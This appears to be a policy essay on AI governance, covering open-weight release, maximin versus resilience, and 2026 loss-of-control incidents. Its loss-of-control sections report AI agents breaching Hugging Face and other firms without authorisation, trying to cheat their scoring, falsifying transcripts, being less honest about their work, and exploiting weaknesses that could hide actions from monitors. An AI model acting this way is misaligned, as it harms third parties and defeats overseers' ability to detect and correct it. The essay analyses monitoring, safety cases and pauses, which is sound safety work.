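When customers use a model on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, update its classifiers and close accounts. It can also start with trusted testers, expand access in stages, and go back a stage if something goes wrong. It cannot take back an attack program that a customer has already written with the model, but it can block further attempts.

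A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up this control. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model where nobody is watching and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In the earlier two-period example, officials could accept a chance of harm of up to about 17% if they could stop the activity, but only 9% if they couldn't. Staged access is like the first case and publishing weights is like the second, so developers need stronger evidence of safety before they publish weights.

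That evidence has to come from tests with the safeguards removed. A year of safe use through the developer's own service would show little about the risk of publishing the weights, because the classifiers and account checks may have prevented the harm. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication. Anthropic cites a RAND report on securing weights that concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

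Developers have good reason to publish a model's weights when the model adds little danger. Outside researchers can then examine the model thoroughly, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a second one protects almost nobody. A developer should therefore compare its model with what attackers can already download, though many small advances beyond the best public model can add up to a large one.

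### Maximin or resilience

Governments also have to decide how far to restrict AI when nobody can estimate the risk precisely. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article, Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Where a technology creates more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, over a flexible wait-and-see approach.

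Tokson is right that the lack of a numerical estimate is no reason to do nothing. But he also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it blocked outweighed the harm it prevented, and maximin leaves out that comparison. If officials judged the worst case by deaths from attacks, maximin would favour a restriction that barely reduced those deaths, however much medical research it prevented. Maximin isn't needed to justify the basic safety requirements he supports for developers if they are inexpensive to meet.

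Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences instead of limiting who can have powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to maintain as more developers learn to build the models, and that a society that relies on them is badly exposed when they fail. Spam filters, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work regardless of which model an attacker uses, and some also work against attackers who don't use AI.

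This argument is strongest for fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where defenders get frequent feedback and can survive their mistakes. It is weaker for biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill many people despite what defenders had learned from earlier failures, and vaccines and DNA screening take years to put in place.

Restricting AI models can give governments time to build those defences. Suppose governments need three years to make every DNA supplier screen its orders, and developers can keep a dangerous AI capability from the public for two. That leaves one year without protection instead of three. If governments do nothing in those two years, the restriction only postpones the danger. The biology experts who expected safeguards to cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds were judging limits on AI models and compulsory DNA screening together, so their forecast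 doesn't show how much either would help on its own.

### Advice for each kind of misuse

| Misuse | Precautionary management | Adaptive management |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes | Require cheap checks, such as consent for voice cloning; agree on election rules beforehand | Try controls on a random share of cases, count the frauds and keep what works |
| Cyberattack | Add safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability; give defenders access first | Widen or withdraw access as monitoring results come in; track how fast defenders repair flaws |
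| Chemical and biological weapons | Apply strict safeguards in cases of doubt; do not publish the weights of models that could give substantial help | Repeat trials with current models and more skilled users; revise thresholds openly; never rely on a first attack for evidence |

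## What the two approaches advise on loss of control

No AI system has yet escaped its operators' control with catastrophic results. But in 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into real organisations' systems without being told to, so developers and regulators can now learn from real cases as well as hypothetical ones.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began in a set of hacking tests that OpenAI started on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

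The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. The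 roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account is therefore better evidence of the attack's scale than of why each agent joined it.

Other developers had smaller incidents. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all in tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Another reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program that real systems installed. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in May, one of Google's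 Gemini models got onto the internet from a misconfigured test and broke into three companies.

Rumours can add incidents to such a list. In November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might have caused outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

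### Near misses as precursors

Nuclear engineers can learn about meltdowns from failures that stopped short of one, which they call precursors. For each precursor, they estimate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. Take a reactor whose operators fail to cool the core one time in 30 once both pumps have failed. If reactors of this type lose both pumps three times in 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns over that period is

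3 × 1/30 = 0.1,

or one in 10,000 reactor-years, even if none has ever happened. Engineers can do this calculation because they know which safeguards remain after each failure and can test those safeguards separately.

Analysts cannot yet agree on the first number for AI, the count of precursors. An analyst could count the Hugging Face attack as one event or as 700. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That is a rate of about 4,100 a year, and most of these incidents must have been far less serious than the July attack.

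The second number, the chance that a precursor turns into a catastrophe, is even less certain. Suppose an analyst counts ten serious incidents, none of which became a catastrophe. Even if each had a 26% chance of becoming one, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes in ten incidents. Suppose also that one forecaster believes 1 in 10 such incidents would end in catastrophe, and another believes 1 in 10,000 would. The analyst's record is less than three times as likely under the second forecaster's estimate as under the first's.

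Investigators could try to measure this chance. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in different circumstances. Researchers could rerun the model in a sealed copy of the original situation, removing one obstacle at a time. The result would be better than a guess, though it would be hard to trust if the model recognised the copy as a test.

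Even a good estimate would go out of date. OpenAI quarantined the internal model that had driven the attack, so nobody will use that model again in the same conditions. The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software from its public service, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Applying the July rate to customers' agents could therefore overestimate their risk by a factor of 100, while applying it to a more capable model tested in the same way might underestimate the risk.

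The record is more useful for finding causes. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This suggests a remedy, and OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Researchers can test whether these rewards work without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

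### Whether developers can learn as they go

Adaptive management works only if harm becomes visible while it is still small. Warning signs did appear before agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the managers who dealt with a related outage did not realise what the agents had been doing. The company's security alerts led it to the attack only on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

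OpenAI handled another model better, following something close to the full adaptive cycle. It gave some staff limited access to a model designed for long tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

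Future harm may grow too fast for such a cycle. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's judgement, from an essay that calls for slower development. But a response that took eight days would be too slow for anything that spreads by itself. If the number of hijacked computers started at one and doubled every 12 hours, a response after eight days would have to deal with about 65,000, compared with one or two for a response within an hour.

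Faster responses depend on monitoring. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on the July tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, it raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, another model reached the internet during training because of a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

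The replay is the weaker of these two results, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like and had used that knowledge to improve its monitors. It resembles the slope models that engineers adjust until they reproduce a known collapse. The September breach was a fairer test because it was new, but it was only one event. METR and Redwood have since found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

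Much of the monitoring also relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

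A fall in monitorability can look like an improvement in behaviour. Suppose monitors catch 90% of harmful actions when the model has written out its intention and 30% when it has not. If the model writes out its intention 80% of the time, the monitors catch 78 of every 100 harmful actions. If that share drops to 40%, they catch 54, so alerts fall by almost a third even though the model takes just as many harmful actions. A developer who counts alerts to judge whether a new safeguard works therefore needs to measure monitorability as well, for example by planting harmful actions and seeing how many the monitors catch.

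If a grader penalises a model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. For this reason, OpenAI's proposed rules for training would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Verma (2026) argued on 3 December, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed, because its monitoring has improved greatly since July but the reasoning that the monitors depend on has become less informative.

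A developer must also be able to undo a step that goes wrong. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other alerts, OpenAI was aiming in August to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying, and it gave staff another 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert was false before they had to pause the work. On that schedule, the 35-second shutdown would be about 1% of the total time, and the rest would be spent sending and checking the alert.

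Stopping a model does not reverse what it has already done. During the July attack, agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public collection, and nobody can retrieve copies that other people may have made. If a model moved its own weights to computers elsewhere, its developer could no longer shut it down directly.

Small steps with close monitoring are therefore reasonable while a model stays on its developer's computers and can affect little outside them. They become less reasonable when the developer connects the model to the internet, lets it work unattended for longer or uses it to build the next model. Each change gives people less time to notice a failure and less power to reverse it.

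### Showing safety before going on

Under precautionary management, developers would have to show that a model is safe enough before they continue training it or release it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI fell far short of this. They compared frontier development to walking through a minefield, where a company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those it cannot yet detect. They judged that most of the policies dealt with detectable mines, some made an effort at better detection, and hardly any allowed for the rest.

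Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the ability was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues use this example to argue that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including from dangers nobody has identified, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefits.

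They are right that a company cannot work out its total risk by listing the dangers it knows about. But the number they ask for would be very hard to check. Experts' estimates already differ widely for a clearly described epidemic, and an estimate for unidentified dangers would be even less certain, so a company could easily choose a convenient one. Their criticism that Anthropic's policy has no standards for training has held up better. The largest incident of the following year came from a model OpenAI was testing internally and never intended to release.

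Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the observation that experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI but generally accept that it isn't zero. They then argue that the precautionary principle, in a form close to the Rio Declaration's, is a general principle of international law. Human-rights law also obliges states to protect life, not only to refrain from taking it.

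They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, so a state that rejects their reading of it could reject the conclusion. A state could also accept the duty and claim to have met it just by requiring developers to report incidents, since the argument does not establish how much more it would have to do. The argument is more useful against governments that refuse to act at all until someone proves the danger.

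Safety cases offer a more practical way to shift the burden of proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

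On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

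The proposed rules cover the model's behaviour, its containment and its monitoring. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. They would also use their own models to attack the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain those models, and keep records that agents cannot alter. The records need this protection because agents can falsify them. METR found that agents in the July attack had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

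A simple safety case might put a number on each layer of protection. Suppose a developer shows that a model tries to escape in at most 1 training run in 10, that the sandbox fails against 1 attempt in 20, and that the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. If the layers fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape would be at most 1 in 2,000 per run. A reviewer should ask whether the layers tend to fail together. If a model skilled enough to beat the sandbox also evades the monitors half the time, the chance could be as high as 1 in 400.

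Reviewers can test claims of this kind by trying to break each layer. No feasible number of trials could show that a training run has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, so a regulator who demanded proof of this would in effect be banning the training. She could instead ask for good evidence that the developer can contain the next model and stop it in time. Careful developers could meet that requirement, and she could tighten it as models improved.

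As a precaution, OpenAI's proposal has two gaps. It covers reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express points out. OpenAI also has no outside body that could stop a training run, only its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. This matters because a safety case is convincing only if someone other than its writer can reject it.

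### The price of waiting

Precaution has already raised OpenAI's expenses and delayed its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The pause that summer suspended research, including some safety research, which OpenAI moved to its more secure systems first. A long general halt could therefore slow the safety research needed to end it.

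The larger harm from a pause is lost benefits, such as a medicine that researchers find a year later because they lacked a better model. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was worthwhile only if officials learned something from it. The same is true here, so a pause should be designed to answer a specific question. OpenAI learned something useful when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September. It had teams of agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from the monitors.

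A company that stops alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. Suppose the leader's next model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 1% chance, for a total of about 1.5%. If the leader pauses and reduces its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1.1%. But if the rival then rushes and its risk rises to 1.5%, the total becomes 1.6%, slightly worse than without the pause. The objection doesn't show that pausing alone is always useless, because the result depends on how rivals respond, and that has to be judged from evidence.

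Companies could reduce the problem by making their restraint conditional. After OpenAI withheld a model in September, the blogger thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic, which then had the strongest model, should release no new large model until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another company caught up. Model releases are public, so each company could check that the other was keeping to such an arrangement. But outsiders could not see whether a company was still training a more capable model in private, where the July incident began.

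### What the companies did in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three early company policies it compared all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Collman and colleagues noticed that it later dropped a related commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the pledge to pause, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

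That change follows from the argument about rivals, and no incident prompted it. But it means that the commitment lapses when competition is closest and a company is most tempted to hurry. Both companies later paused anyway in response to events.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends staff access to a model for long tasks (reported in July) | Misbehaviour during limited internal use |
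| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (announced in August) | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training for several weeks (announced in August) | Followed its disclosure of break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model reached the internet during training |
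| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests |

Only the last decision came wholly before the model had done any reported harm. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it sometimes acted without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. This weakens the decision as evidence of precaution, since a company has commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceives its customers. It may have no such reasons when a dangerous model is useful and popular.

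The August pause was partly precautionary, because OpenAI had set the Critical threshold before any model reached it. The other pauses were reactions. They do show that OpenAI was learning, since it took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the early summer but minutes to spot the breach in September. But developers can learn this way only from failures they survive and notice. One of the people who investigated the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If later models are better at hiding what they do, a year without detected failures could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that they can no longer see it.

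By the end of the year, several company leaders and governments were calling for restraint without waiting for another accident. In September, Amodei asked the industry to pace development. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. The leaders of Finland and Norway have gone further, calling for mandatory safety and control tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them. On 18 November, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access and require one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release to customers.

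A legal ban would take the decision away from companies that lose money by waiting, which no voluntary pause has done. But a ban that applied only at release would not have covered the July attack, and a capable model might recognise the test and pass it. Governments that adopt the Finnish and Norwegian proposal should therefore extend it to training and internal use, and require developers to show that they could still stop a model if its test results were wrong.
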